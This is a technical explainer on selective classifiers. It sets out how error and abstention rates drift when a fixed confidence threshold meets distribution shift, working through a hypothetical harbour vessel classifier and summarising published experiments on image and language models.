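# How error and abstention rates drift when a classifier's abstention threshold meets new conditions

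## What a selective classifier is and how its threshold is set

A selective classifier can either answer or abstain on each input. It combines an ordinary classifier, which assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, with a rule that decides which of those assignments to release. Engineers use selective classifiers where a wrong label does damage and a person can take over the hard cases, as in reading medical slides or monitoring a coast by radar. The rule usually compares a score for each input with a threshold chosen before the system went into service. When weather, traffic or sensors later change and the threshold stays the same, both the error rate among the answers and the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains can change.

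A hypothetical harbour station uses a classifier to label vessels in radar and camera images as cargo ships, ferries, fishing boats or pleasure craft. For each image, the classifier produces a label and a confidence score, which it uses to rank images from least to most trustworthy. The abstention threshold is the confidence score below which the system withholds the label and sends the image to an operator, who labels the vessel instead.

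A common choice of score is the highest output of the softmax layer, the last stage of a neural network, which turns raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities but often are not. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this matters less for abstention than it might seem, because a threshold only needs scores that rank answers well. If every wrong answer scored below every right one, some threshold would separate them perfectly, whatever the numbers were, though no real score ranks answers that well.

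### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the two quantities that researchers still use. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers input $x$ and 0 if it refuses. Then

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, $y$ is the correct label, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $E$ is an average over some population of inputs. Coverage is therefore the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both depend on the population as well as the threshold, and together they are the threshold's operating point on that population.

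Suppose the harbour classifier sees 1,000 images and would label 900 correctly. At a threshold of 0.8, it labels 800 images and gets 24 wrong, so coverage is 80 percent and selective risk is 3 percent. The 24 are silent errors, because their confidence passed the threshold and nobody gets an alert. The other 200 images go to the operator. The classifier would have labelled 76 of these wrongly and 124 correctly, and those 124 are needless refusals.

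Selective risk alone is a poor measure of how the station is doing. If a much higher threshold lets through 100 images with 3 errors, selective risk is still 3 percent, but there are an eighth as many silent errors and the operator has 900 images to review. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selective risk, the chance that a released answer is wrong, from generalised risk, the chance that an incoming image will end as a silent error. Generalised risk here is 2.4 percent at the lower threshold and 0.3 percent at the higher one.

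### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves through its whole range. It can be computed by sorting the calibration data (the labelled inputs used to set the threshold) by confidence, highest first. With a threshold just below the top score, the classifier accepts only the first image. Lowering the threshold past each subsequent score adds one more. When the classifier has accepted $k$ of the $n$ images, coverage is $k/n$ and selective risk is the number of errors among those $k$ images divided by $k$.

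Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on such a curve using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that labelled 93.54 percent of the validation photographs correctly. They chose each threshold on about 5,000 photographs and tested it on about 5,000 others.

| Coverage on test pictures | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 97.84% | 5.72% |
| 95.96% | 4.86% |
| 93.18% | 3.80% |
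| 89.66% | 2.61% |
| 84.66% | 1.49% |
| 78.56% | 0.92% |

Refusing about a fifth of the pictures brought the error rate on the rest below 1 percent. The network made errors on only about 6.5 percent of all pictures, so it must have refused many that it would have classified correctly, roughly three in four of the refused ones. The curve does not show these needless refusals.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies the same procedure to medical images. It keeps the most confident share of a classifier's predictions, defers the rest and varies the share to draw the curve. The experiment used five splits of the data, each with its own temperature, a divisor that softens or sharpens the network's outputs. The paper warns that a curve pooled from all five splits can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate curves, because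 a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing under different temperatures.

At full coverage, the curve ends at the classifier's ordinary error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener were most interested in the other end, where the system must make no errors. They worked in a noise-free setting in which some candidate classifier is perfect. If the number of candidates is finite, a learner can guarantee zero error while refusing a share of inputs inversely proportional to the number of training examples. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero error must refuse every input.

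Researchers usually compare confidence scores by the area under the curve, where lower is better. A score that ranks at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses as a baseline in a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret the area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. A harbour station, however, runs at one threshold, and the score with the smaller area may be the worse one there.

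The area also weighs errors unevenly. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites it as an average of losses in which errors with higher-ranked confidence get more weight. This is because an error near the top of the ranking is included in the error rate at almost every coverage, including low coverages, where there are few other answers to dilute it. With 1,000 images, an error at rank 1 adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error at rank 500. Traub and colleagues consider this excessive and propose the area under generalised risk instead, where the ratio is about two. The change altered the ranking of confidence scores on five of their six data sets.

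The area also doesn't reflect what kind of error the system makes. *UtilityBench* (2026), which is about language models, proves that two systems can have equal selective risk at every coverage even though their errors differ in how serious they are, and that the system with the lower utility can have the better area. In the area for the station's classifier, calling a ferry a cargo ship counts the same as calling a fishing boat a ferry.

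### Three ways to choose the threshold

The oldest method assigns a penalty to refusing. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He chose the decisions with the lowest expected penalty, using weights fixed in advance. El-Yaniv and Wiener list this paper and Chow's 1970 paper among the earliest in the field. Highleyman (1962) restated the solution for the case that later writers mostly assume, with one penalty for all errors, a smaller one for all refusals and none for correct answers.

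Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a refusal at $c$. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the true probability of the likeliest class given image $x$. Answering with that class costs $1-p_{\max}(x)$ on average, and refusing costs $c$ whatever the image shows. Chow's rule is to answer when

$$p_{\max}(x) \ge 1-c$$

and to refuse otherwise, the form in which Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, presents it, with the threshold left as a function of the cost. If a refusal costs a twentieth of an error, the station should answer only when the likeliest class has a probability of at least 95 percent. The rule is optimal for a simple reason. The total expected cost is an average over images, and the decision on one image does not affect the cost of any other, so taking the cheaper option each time gives the lowest total. With two classes, a price above one half switches refusal off altogether,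 because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half.

All of this depends on knowing the true probabilities. Chow (1957) assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known, whereas a neural network only estimates the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

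It can also be hard to put a number on how bad an abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Their alternative is to set a target risk. The station states the highest selective risk it will accept, say 2 percent, and chooses the threshold that lets the classifier answer the most images within that limit. This requires labelled calibration data to count the errors. A threshold that just meets the target on those images may exceed it on new ones by chance. A certified threshold includes a margin for this, so that under stated assumptions selective risk stays under the target with a stated probability.

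The remaining method fixes a target coverage and accepts whatever selective risk results. It suits a station whose operator can look at no more than 200 of every thousand images. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this kind of limit when the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the refused inputs. Setting the threshold requires only sorting the scores and cutting off the lowest fifth, so no labels are needed. Chow formulated this problem in 1957 as finding the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, although Franc and colleagues, writing in 2021, knew of no existing formal definition.

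Franc and colleagues showed that the three problems share a solution when the distribution of inputs and labels is known. In each case, the best rule computes the probability of error for each input, answers if it is below a cut-off and refuses if it is above, with a weighted coin toss if many inputs fall exactly at the cut-off. The problems differ in how the cut-off is set. If refusing carries a fixed penalty, the cut-off equals that penalty. If there is a target risk, the cut-off is usually above the target, because easy images pull the average down. For example, if 900 images each have a 1 percent chance of error and 100 have an 11 percent chance, the station can answer all of them and still average 2 percent. If there is a target coverage, the cut-off depends on how the chance of error is distributed across the incoming images.

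When the mix of easy and hard images changes, the correct threshold for either target changes too. A threshold set by weighing errors against abstentions stays correct as long as the classifier's probabilities stay calibrated, but in practice they often don't.

### Changes of condition

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, use the same formulas for coverage and selective risk under new conditions, but take the averages over the new population. A population can change in several ways, and the kind of change affects what a threshold can still do.

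Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. The harbour moves a camera, and ships that used to appear from the side now appear from the bow, but the correct label for a ferry is still "ferry". Liang and colleagues test this case with wildlife photographs from camera sites absent from the training data.

Class-mix shift is a change in how often each known class occurs. In July pleasure craft outnumber everything else, though boats of each class look the same as they did in January. This changes the class probabilities for a doubtful image, so a small blurred hull is more likely to be a pleasure craft in July than in January. A classifier that still has January's class frequencies built in will apply Chow's rule to incorrect probabilities.

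In new-class shift, some inputs, such as an uncrewed survey vessel, belong to none of the system's classes. Any answer to such an input is an error, so refusing is never needless. Liang and colleagues call this "label shift", a name that many other researchers use for class-mix shift.

The relation between input and label can change too. Suppose fishing boats start to carry radar reflectors that give them the echo of a much larger ship. An echo that used to come from a cargo ship now often comes from a fishing boat, and the radar image need not look unusual.

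Loss of evidence means that each input contains less information, for example because the radar delivers four sweeps per vessel instead of sixteen, or the camera lowers its resolution to save bandwidth. This overlaps with covariate shift, since different inputs now occur, but it differs in what training can fix. More training can correct errors on unfamiliar views but can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, so even the best possible classifier has to make more errors or abstain more often. Rabanser gives the example of a self-driving car, which should slow down or stop when dense fog or heavy rain degrades its camera image. Several of these changes may occur on the same night in the harbour.

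### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike the training data, cannot replace selective classification, which identifies inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong. Both tasks require rejecting the same inputs under new-class shift, but they can differ in other cases. The classifier may correctly label a ferry seen from a camera angle absent from its training data, yet confuse two small boats in an ordinary image taken on a clear day. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject the ferry image and accept the one of the small boats.

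Liang and colleagues argue that the usual measures of detection do not reflect how well a system classifies the inputs it accepts. To illustrate this, they mixed photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, with photographs of objects outside those classes, and compared two confidence scores. The standard measure of separation is the chance that a random familiar picture scores above a random unfamiliar one, and it was 0.944 for one score and 0.765 for the other. This measure does not depend on whether the classifier labels the pictures correctly. The classifier was right on just under 89 percent of the ImageNet photographs, so even a detector that accepted every familiar picture and rejected every unfamiliar one would have left a selective risk of about 11 percent.

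## Why a fixed threshold gives different error and refusal rates under new conditions

The error rate at a fixed threshold can change because selective risk depends on both the threshold $\tau$ and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of the inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which deals with language models whose inputs change over time, therefore writes selective risk as $R_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)$. At the harbour station, $\tau$ stays at 0.8 all year, while $\mathcal{D}$ changes with the fog and the traffic.

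Three quantities determine the operating point. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy if it answered everything, $p$ the share of its correct labels that pass the threshold, and $q$ the share of its wrong labels that pass. Then

$$\text{coverage} = ap + (1-a)q, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-a)q}{ap + (1-a)q}.$$

The term $ap$ is the share of images that get a correct answer, and $(1-a)q$ is the share that end as silent errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats the decision to answer as a second classification problem, in which releasing a correct label is a true positive and releasing a wrong one is a false positive. This makes $p$ the true positive rate and $q$ the false positive rate. Moving the threshold changes $p$ and $q$ but not $a$, which depends only on the classifier and the images.

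It is often easier to work with the ratio of wrong to correct answers:

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{correct answers}} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{q}{p}.$$

The first factor is the odds of an error before the classifier refuses anything, and the second is the factor by which refusing changes those odds. If $q/p$ is 1, the station refuses images without lowering its error rate.

### Four cases at one threshold

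The table applies these formulas to 10,000 images under four invented sets of conditions, with the threshold the same throughout.

| Case | $a$ | $p$ | $q$ | Correct answers | Silent errors | Needless refusals | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 8,100 | 200 | 900 | 83% | 2.4% |
| A: confidence falls everywhere | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3,600 | 100 | 4,400 | 37% | 2.7% |
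| B: confident mistakes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5,400 | 2,400 | 600 | 78% | 30.8% |
| C: only accuracy changes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5,400 | 800 | 600 | 62% | 12.9% |

In Case A, haze blurs every image and all the scores drop. The classifier would now get 2,000 images wrong instead of 1,000, but so few of its labels pass the threshold that silent errors fall from 200 to 100. Selective risk hardly changes. The operator's queue grows from 1,700 images to 6,300, including 4,400 that the classifier would have labelled correctly. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a milder version of this effect. Cutting a model's input from 18 video frames to 6 left selective risk near 9 percent at the same threshold but lowered coverage from 63.7 to 53.7 percent.

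Case B is more dangerous and much harder to notice. The odds of an error before refusal are six times as high, and $q/p$ has tripled, so the odds of an error among the answers are eighteen times as high. Silent errors have risen from 200 to 2,400, but coverage has dropped by only five percentage points. An operator who judged the system by the length of the queue would see 2,200 images instead of 1,700 and might attribute the increase to a busy day.

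A classifier can be confident about images it has no basis for labelling because a softmax score largely reflects how far an image lies from the boundaries between the known classes. An image can be far from every boundary yet unlike anything in the training data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) gives this as the reason selective classifiers fail to reject some images from outside their training distribution. At the harbour, the network might confidently label an uncrewed survey vessel a fishing boat because the vessel's image falls deep inside the region assigned to that class.

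In Case C, selective risk is more than five times the baseline, even though the score separates right from wrong labels exactly as well as before. The classifier makes four times as many errors, and the threshold still accepts a fifth of them. There are also fewer correct answers, so errors make up a larger share of what is accepted. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of change by mixing exam questions that a language model could solve with ones it could not, in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. When unsolvable questions were common, many runs never reached the confidence cut-off at which the model was supposed to stop and answer.

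Case C is probably too optimistic for most real shifts. Jones and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate what a classifier's selective accuracy would be on a group of inputs where it is less accurate, if $p$ and $q$ were the same as in the whole population. On their five data sets, the actual selective accuracy for the least accurate group was generally well below the calculated value.

A simple model helps to explain this. Jones and colleagues define an input's margin as the classifier's confidence if its label is right and minus that confidence if the label is wrong, where zero confidence means undecided. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1.28 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1. The classifier is then 90 percent accurate, with a coverage of 62 percent and a selective risk of 1.8 percent. Now suppose bad weather lowers every margin by 1.03,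 which reduces accuracy to 60 percent. If $p$ and $q$ stayed the same, selective risk would be 10 percent, but it rises to 32 percent, and coverage falls to 33 percent. This happens because $p$ falls from 0.68 to 0.38 as labels that were comfortably right become doubtful, while $q$ rises from 0.11 to 0.26 as labels that were slightly wrong become confidently wrong. Jones and colleagues prove a general version for groups within one population. If the margins have a log-concave density (a family that includes the normal distribution) and one group's margin distribution is that of the others shifted down, that group does not beat the yardstick at any threshold.

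Class-mix shift can change all three quantities even though no class has become harder. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that under this kind of shift, anything computed from the input keeps the same distribution within each class. Each class therefore keeps its own coverage and silent error rate, and only the proportions of the classes change. Suppose the station answers 90 percent of images of large vessels and makes silent errors on 1 percent, while for small craft it answers 60 percent and makes silent errors on 6 percent. In January, when four in five vessels are large, coverage is 84 percent and selective risk is 2.4 percent. In July, when seven in ten are small, coverage is 69 percent and selective risk is 6.5 percent.

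### Movement along the curve and movement of the curve

An operating point can move along the same risk-coverage curve, or the curve itself can change. Changing the threshold can fully reverse a move along the curve, but it can't restore the original curve.

A pure slide along the risk-coverage curve happens when the scores change but the labels and the ranking of the images by score don't. Suppose a firmware update makes the camera images slightly flatter, which lowers every confidence score by 0.1 and leaves every label the same. The threshold of 0.8 now accepts only the images that would have passed 0.9 before the update. Coverage falls, and selective risk usually falls too. If the station lowers the threshold to 0.7, it answers the same images as before. An update that raised every score would increase coverage and usually selective risk, and a higher threshold would reverse this. The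 curve doesn't move in either case because it depends on the scores only through their ranking. Jones and colleagues prove this for any transformation that preserves the order of the scores.

The curve has to move when accuracy changes, because at full coverage selective risk equals $1-a$. In Cases B and C, that end of the curve rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. How much a better threshold, or even a better score, could recover is limited by a simple count. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which is about diagnosing rare diseases, uses this count as a test to run before anyone tries to improve a confidence score. The answered set can't contain more correct labels than the classifier produced, so at coverage $c$

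$$\text{selective risk} \ge 1 - \frac{a}{c}.$$

At 60 percent accuracy, selective risk is at least 27.7 percent at the baseline coverage of 83 percent, and at least 23.1 percent at Case B's coverage of 78 percent. Even a score that ranked every right label above every wrong one would therefore have cut the error rate at Case B's coverage by only about a quarter. To return to a selective risk of 2.4 percent, the station would have to refuse at least 38 percent of its images, however good the score.

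Case A combines both movements. A lower threshold would avoid many of the needless refusals. But accuracy has dropped to 80 percent, so selective risk at 83 percent coverage can't be lower than 3.6 percent, and the baseline point is no longer on the curve.

The curve can also move when accuracy stays the same but the ranking gets worse. If $a$ stays at 0.90 while $p$ falls to 0.85 and $q$ rises to 0.65, coverage is still 83 percent, but selective risk rises from 2.4 to 7.8 percent. This increase can't be detected from the refusal rate or the classifier's overall accuracy, because neither changes. Rabanser compared classifiers' curves with the curve that a perfect ranking would give, and found that the gap widened as the shift in the inputs became more severe. In those tests, then, the ranking got worse as well as the accuracy.

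Most of the usual measures detect only one of the two movements. The area under the risk-coverage curve shows whether the curve has moved, but not whether the threshold now falls at a different point along it. *SIEVES* (2026), which scores the visual evidence behind a model's answers to questions about pictures, therefore adds a separate test that sets one threshold on one dataset and applies it unchanged to five others. The paper cautions that even good results in this test don't establish control of the risk under shift. A worse curve also doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk at the old threshold. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the curve was less favourable on a second collection of texts, but the thresholds carried over from the first kept risk broadly near its targets.

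After the curve has moved, the station can still change its threshold, but every choice gives a point on the new curve. It may be able to restore the old selective risk by refusing more, or the old coverage by accepting more errors, but it can't restore both if the new curve lies above the old one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats the effect of shift separately from the chance error of setting a threshold on a small sample. A larger calibration set reduces the chance error. For shift, the paper's suggestions include reweighting the old data to resemble the new and retraining the classifier on examples from the new conditions.

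### When a stricter threshold raises the error rate

Raising the threshold in bad weather lowers coverage or leaves it the same, but it doesn't always lower selective risk.

Suppose a higher threshold removes a fraction $d_r$ of the correct answers the station was releasing and a fraction $d_w$ of the wrong ones. The ratio of wrong to correct answers is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1-d_w}{1-d_r},$$

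so selective risk rises whenever $d_r$ is larger than $d_w$. Put another way, it rises when the images between the old threshold and the new one have a lower error rate than the answered images as a whole. The station is then throwing out its safer answers and keeping the more dangerous ones.

This could easily happen in Case B. If the classifier is very confident in its mistakes there, a higher threshold might remove half of the 5,400 correct answers but only a fifth of the 2,400 wrong ones, leaving 2,700 correct and 1,920 wrong. Selective risk would rise from 30.8 to 41.6 percent, and coverage would fall from 78 to 46 percent, giving the operator more work.

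Jones and colleagues give the exact condition for this never to happen. At threshold $\tau$, let $r(\tau)$ be the share of all images that get a correct answer and $w(\tau)$ the share that end as silent errors. Both can only shrink as the threshold rises. With a prime for the rate of change, a stricter threshold never raises selective risk exactly when

$$-\frac{w'(\tau)}{w(\tau)} \ge -\frac{r'(\tau)}{r(\tau)} \quad \text{at every } \tau.$$

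The left side is the rate at which a small increase in the threshold removes wrong answers, as a proportion of the wrong answers still accepted. The right side is the same rate for correct answers.

If the margin distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, as the normal distribution does, a stricter threshold never raises selective risk when the classifier is right at least half the time at full coverage, and never lowers it when the classifier is right less often than that. For example, normal margins with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1 make the classifier right on 31 percent of images. Selective risk is then 69 percent with no refusals, 82 percent at a threshold of 1 and 92 percent at a threshold of 2. It rises because the classifier is more likely to be wrong on images where it is more confident, which are those with margins further from zero.

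Jones and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, and the network learned to associate blond hair with women. It labelled fewer than half of the blond men correctly. As the threshold rose, overall accuracy improved, but accuracy on blond men got worse. Someone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that abstention was working well. If a later population consisted mostly of blond men, raising the threshold would increase the overall error rate.

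A classifier that is right more than half the time can still become less accurate as the threshold rises, because real margin distributions are often lopsided. In two other data sets, one of birds and one of chest X-rays, the network classified more than half of its worst group correctly, yet accuracy on that group rose and then fell as the threshold increased. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also notes that accuracy may not improve steadily as the threshold rises, and it selects thresholds with a method that doesn't require steady improvement.

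### The argument from calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the inputs that receive a score of 0.9, the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, and likewise for every other value. There is a simple argument that such a score protects the station from rising error rates:

1. Under the new conditions, the classifier is right on a share $s$ of the images with confidence $s$, for every value of $s$.
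2. The station answers only images with confidence of at least $t$.
3. Among answered images that share a score $s$, the error rate is therefore $1-s$, which is at most $1-t$.
4. Selective risk is a weighted average of these error rates, so it is also at most $1-t$.

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proves this for two classes, but the result doesn't limit how far coverage can fall. When fog makes the images harder to read, a calibrated score falls along with the classifier's chance of being right, so the classifier refuses more images. Selective risk stays below the ceiling while the queue grows, much as in Case A.

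The reasoning is valid, but selective risk can still change below the ceiling. With a threshold of 0.9, a station whose accepted images all score 0.99 has a selective risk of 1 percent. If those scores all drop to 0.91, the risk rises to 9 percent, which is still within the 10 percent limit. Calibration also doesn't make a score useful. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that a model that always outputs the overall frequency of the outcome is calibrated but not necessarily accurate, and *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the same point. A vessel classifier that is right 85 percent of the time could give every image a confidence of 0.85. It would be perfectly calibrated, but it would answer every image at a threshold of 0.8 and none at 0.9.

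The weak point is the first premise, and in particular the words "under the new conditions". Engineers calibrate a score on data they already have. Suppose that among the station's images with a score of 0.9, the classifier is right on 95 percent of those taken by day and 60 percent of those taken at night. If the calibration data contain six such day images for every night image, the average is

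$$\frac{6 \times 0.95 + 1 \times 0.60}{7} = 0.90,$$

and the score passes any check of its calibration at that value. In winter the mix becomes even, and the same score of 0.9 is right only 77.5 percent of the time. If all the accepted images have this score, selective risk is 22.5 percent, although the argument promised at most 10.

Only the mix of day and night images has changed in this example. The classifier is the same and each kind of image is as hard to classify as before, so this is covariate shift in its simplest form. The calibration held only for an average over the two groups, which have different chances of being classified correctly, and that average changed with the mix.

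A score that gave the true chance of being right for each image would not have this problem. It would give these day images 0.95 and these night images 0.60, and it would stay calibrated in any mixture of them. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) makes the same point about a classifier that could learn the true relation between input and label. It adds that if a classifier can't learn that relation, its calibration on the old data might not carry over. Wang and colleagues observe that if confidence were the probability of being correct, choosing a threshold would mean choosing an error rate, but that existing confidence signals rarely have this property.

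Under class-mix shift, even a score that was exactly right for every image in January can be wrong in July. Suppose that in January a blurred hull has a 0.9 probability of being a fishing boat and a 0.1 probability of being a pleasure craft, or odds of nine to one. If pleasure craft are five times as common relative to fishing boats in July, the odds become nine to five. The label "fishing boat" is then right for only 64 percent of these images, but the classifier still gives them a score of 0.9.

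Fisch and colleagues try to repair the first premise by refusing more inputs. They train a second network to reject inputs whose confidence is likely to be misstated, so that the remaining predictions are better calibrated. At an even mix of day and night, such a network could make the score of 0.9 accurate again by refusing five of every six night images, but only if it had learned which images have misstated scores. Fisch and colleagues train it on artificially altered data, and they say it isn't guaranteed to work on kinds of change that weren't in its training.

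Moreo's main result shows how hard the first premise is to meet. He proves that, for classifiers with two classes, a method that perfectly calibrates scores on any set of new, unlabelled data could also be used to work out the classifier's accuracy on that data, and vice versa. The first direction holds because the average of the true chances of being right is the accuracy. For the other direction, one applies the accuracy estimator to each batch of inputs that share a score, which gives how often predictions with that score are right. If the station doesn't know how often its classifier is right at night, it can't know that the scores are calibrated at night either.

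## What tests have found when the threshold is held fixed

To test a fixed threshold directly, an experimenter chooses it on one population, then measures both coverage and selective risk on another without changing it. Either measure is hard to interpret without the other, since coverage falls in both Case A (lower confidence) and Case C (lost accuracy) and barely changes in Case B (confident mistakes). Drawing a new risk-coverage curve for the new conditions, or comparing classifiers at equal coverage, doesn't test a fixed threshold, because both amount to choosing a new one.

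Two tests from 2026 report both error and abstention rates for language models that pick an answer from a list of options. The options serve as classes, so such a model with an abstention threshold is a selective classifier.

### Fewer frames from the same videos

Jorge Ortiz, in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos, each with five possible answers. There were a hundred questions each on what was visible, the order of events, and why or how something happened. The model first saw 15 to 18 frames from each video, then answered the same questions from six. It had to state its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, and the system abstained when that number was below the threshold.

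| Threshold | Coverage, 18 frames | Selective risk, 18 frames | Coverage, 6 frames | Selective risk, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

At the higher threshold, refused questions rose from 109 to 139 and silent errors fell from 18 to 15, which is a mild Case A. With no threshold, the error rate rose from 23.6 to 27.4 percent, which raises the odds of an error by about a fifth. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better on six frames, and the resulting fall in $q/p$ from about 0.34 to 0.27 cancelled out the rise in the odds.

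With only 161 answers and 15 errors, the true selective risk on six frames could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate change. Ortiz also set the threshold of 0.71 using the same 300 questions on which he reports its results, so the 9.4 percent may be slightly optimistic.

Ortiz draws a harsher conclusion from these figures. He argues that a system can't rely on a threshold tuned on full evidence, because confidence hardly drops when two-thirds of the frames are removed. But at both thresholds, selective risk stayed within a third of a percentage point of its full-evidence value, while coverage fell. He also writes that returning to the original risk would take a much more aggressive threshold, which seems to conflict with the table, where the same threshold gives nearly the same risk. Elsewhere he says that by overconfidence he doesn't mean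 more errors at a given confidence, which would mean his objection isn't about the error rate.

He also uses a questionable standard, comparing the change in confidence with the 67 percent cut in frames as though confidence should fall in proportion. Many questions need only one good frame, and accuracy without refusals fell by just 3.8 percentage points, while average stated confidence fell by 2.8 points. If confidence had dropped by two-thirds, it would have been far too low. The threshold works in one of his examples, a question about how a brown dog holds down a white one. On 18 frames the model answers correctly with a confidence of 1.00, and on six it answers wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, which a threshold of 0.71 refuses.

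His case is stronger with a second confidence score, the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen answer. As the frames were cut, the share of questions scoring at least 0.9 rose from 61 to 63 percent, although accuracy fell from 82.4 to 81.3 percent. When all the frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell to 77.3 percent, but the average score fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. At a station using a score like this, more labels would be wrong and the operator's queue would hardly grow, which is closer to Cases B and C. How far selective risk would rise depends on whether the new mistakes are among the high-scoring answers, which these averages don't show. Still, the loss of evidence barely changed this score, although it did change the other score for the same model and questions.

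### One threshold in nine new environments

*SHIFT-JEV* covers more kinds of change. The researchers trained two open language models, the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, on four tasks that included sorting news stories by topic and answering school science questions. For each confidence score, they certified one threshold to keep selective risk under 10 percent, with 90 percent probability, on a mixture of those four tasks and two others. They then applied each threshold unchanged in nine new environments. With three training runs for each model, this made 27 tests per score.

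One score was the highest probability among the options. The other, a learned score, came from a small statistical model that predicts errors from that probability, its lead over the second-highest, how evenly the remaining probability is spread, and the number of options.

| Model | Confidence score | Tests over the 10% target | Average coverage | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
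| Smaller | Learned | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| Larger | Highest probability | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| Larger | Learned | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |

On the familiar tasks, the learned score had a coverage of 58.8 percent with the smaller model and 89.1 percent with the larger, so coverage fell by 21 and 33 percentage points under new conditions. The 27 tests are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the three runs share their test questions. With the smaller model, the highest probability missed the target five times in every run, so its result is closer to five misses in nine environments than to 15 misses in 27 independent tests. The researchers therefore treat the counts as descriptive.

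Within each environment, the two scores separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so this ability does not explain the gap between them. On the smaller model, the average area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.2287 for the highest probability and 0.2280 for the learned score. On the larger model, the highest probability did slightly better, at 0.0902 against 0.0958. The curves are therefore nearly the same, but a single threshold falls at different points on them depending on the score and the environment. The researchers suggest that a given probability means different things in a list of two options and a list of 77, and that the learned score can adjust for this because the number of options is one of its inputs.

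The advantage didn't extend to every model. On Phi-4-mini, a third language model that the researchers used without further training, the highest probability kept to the 10 percent target in every environment.

Results for single environments are available from one of the three runs. They show the learned score with its threshold unchanged.

| New environment | Coverage, smaller model | Selective risk | Coverage, larger model | Selective risk |
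|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests, 77 intents | 0% | none answered | 0% | none answered |
| Financial posts, 20 topics | 0% | none answered | 0% | none answered |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 18.2% | 27.3% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
| News topics, class imbalance of 10 | 87.3% | 5.4% | 93.2% | 6.1% |
| News topics, class imbalance of 100 | 89.0% | 7.1% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| Requests, half outside the listed intents | 14.0% | 7.2% | 0% | none answered |
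| Options reordered | 61.4% | 9.7% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Option labels reworded | 63.4% | 10.3% | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Near-duplicate option added | 53.4% | 6.5% | 80.3% | 3.8% |

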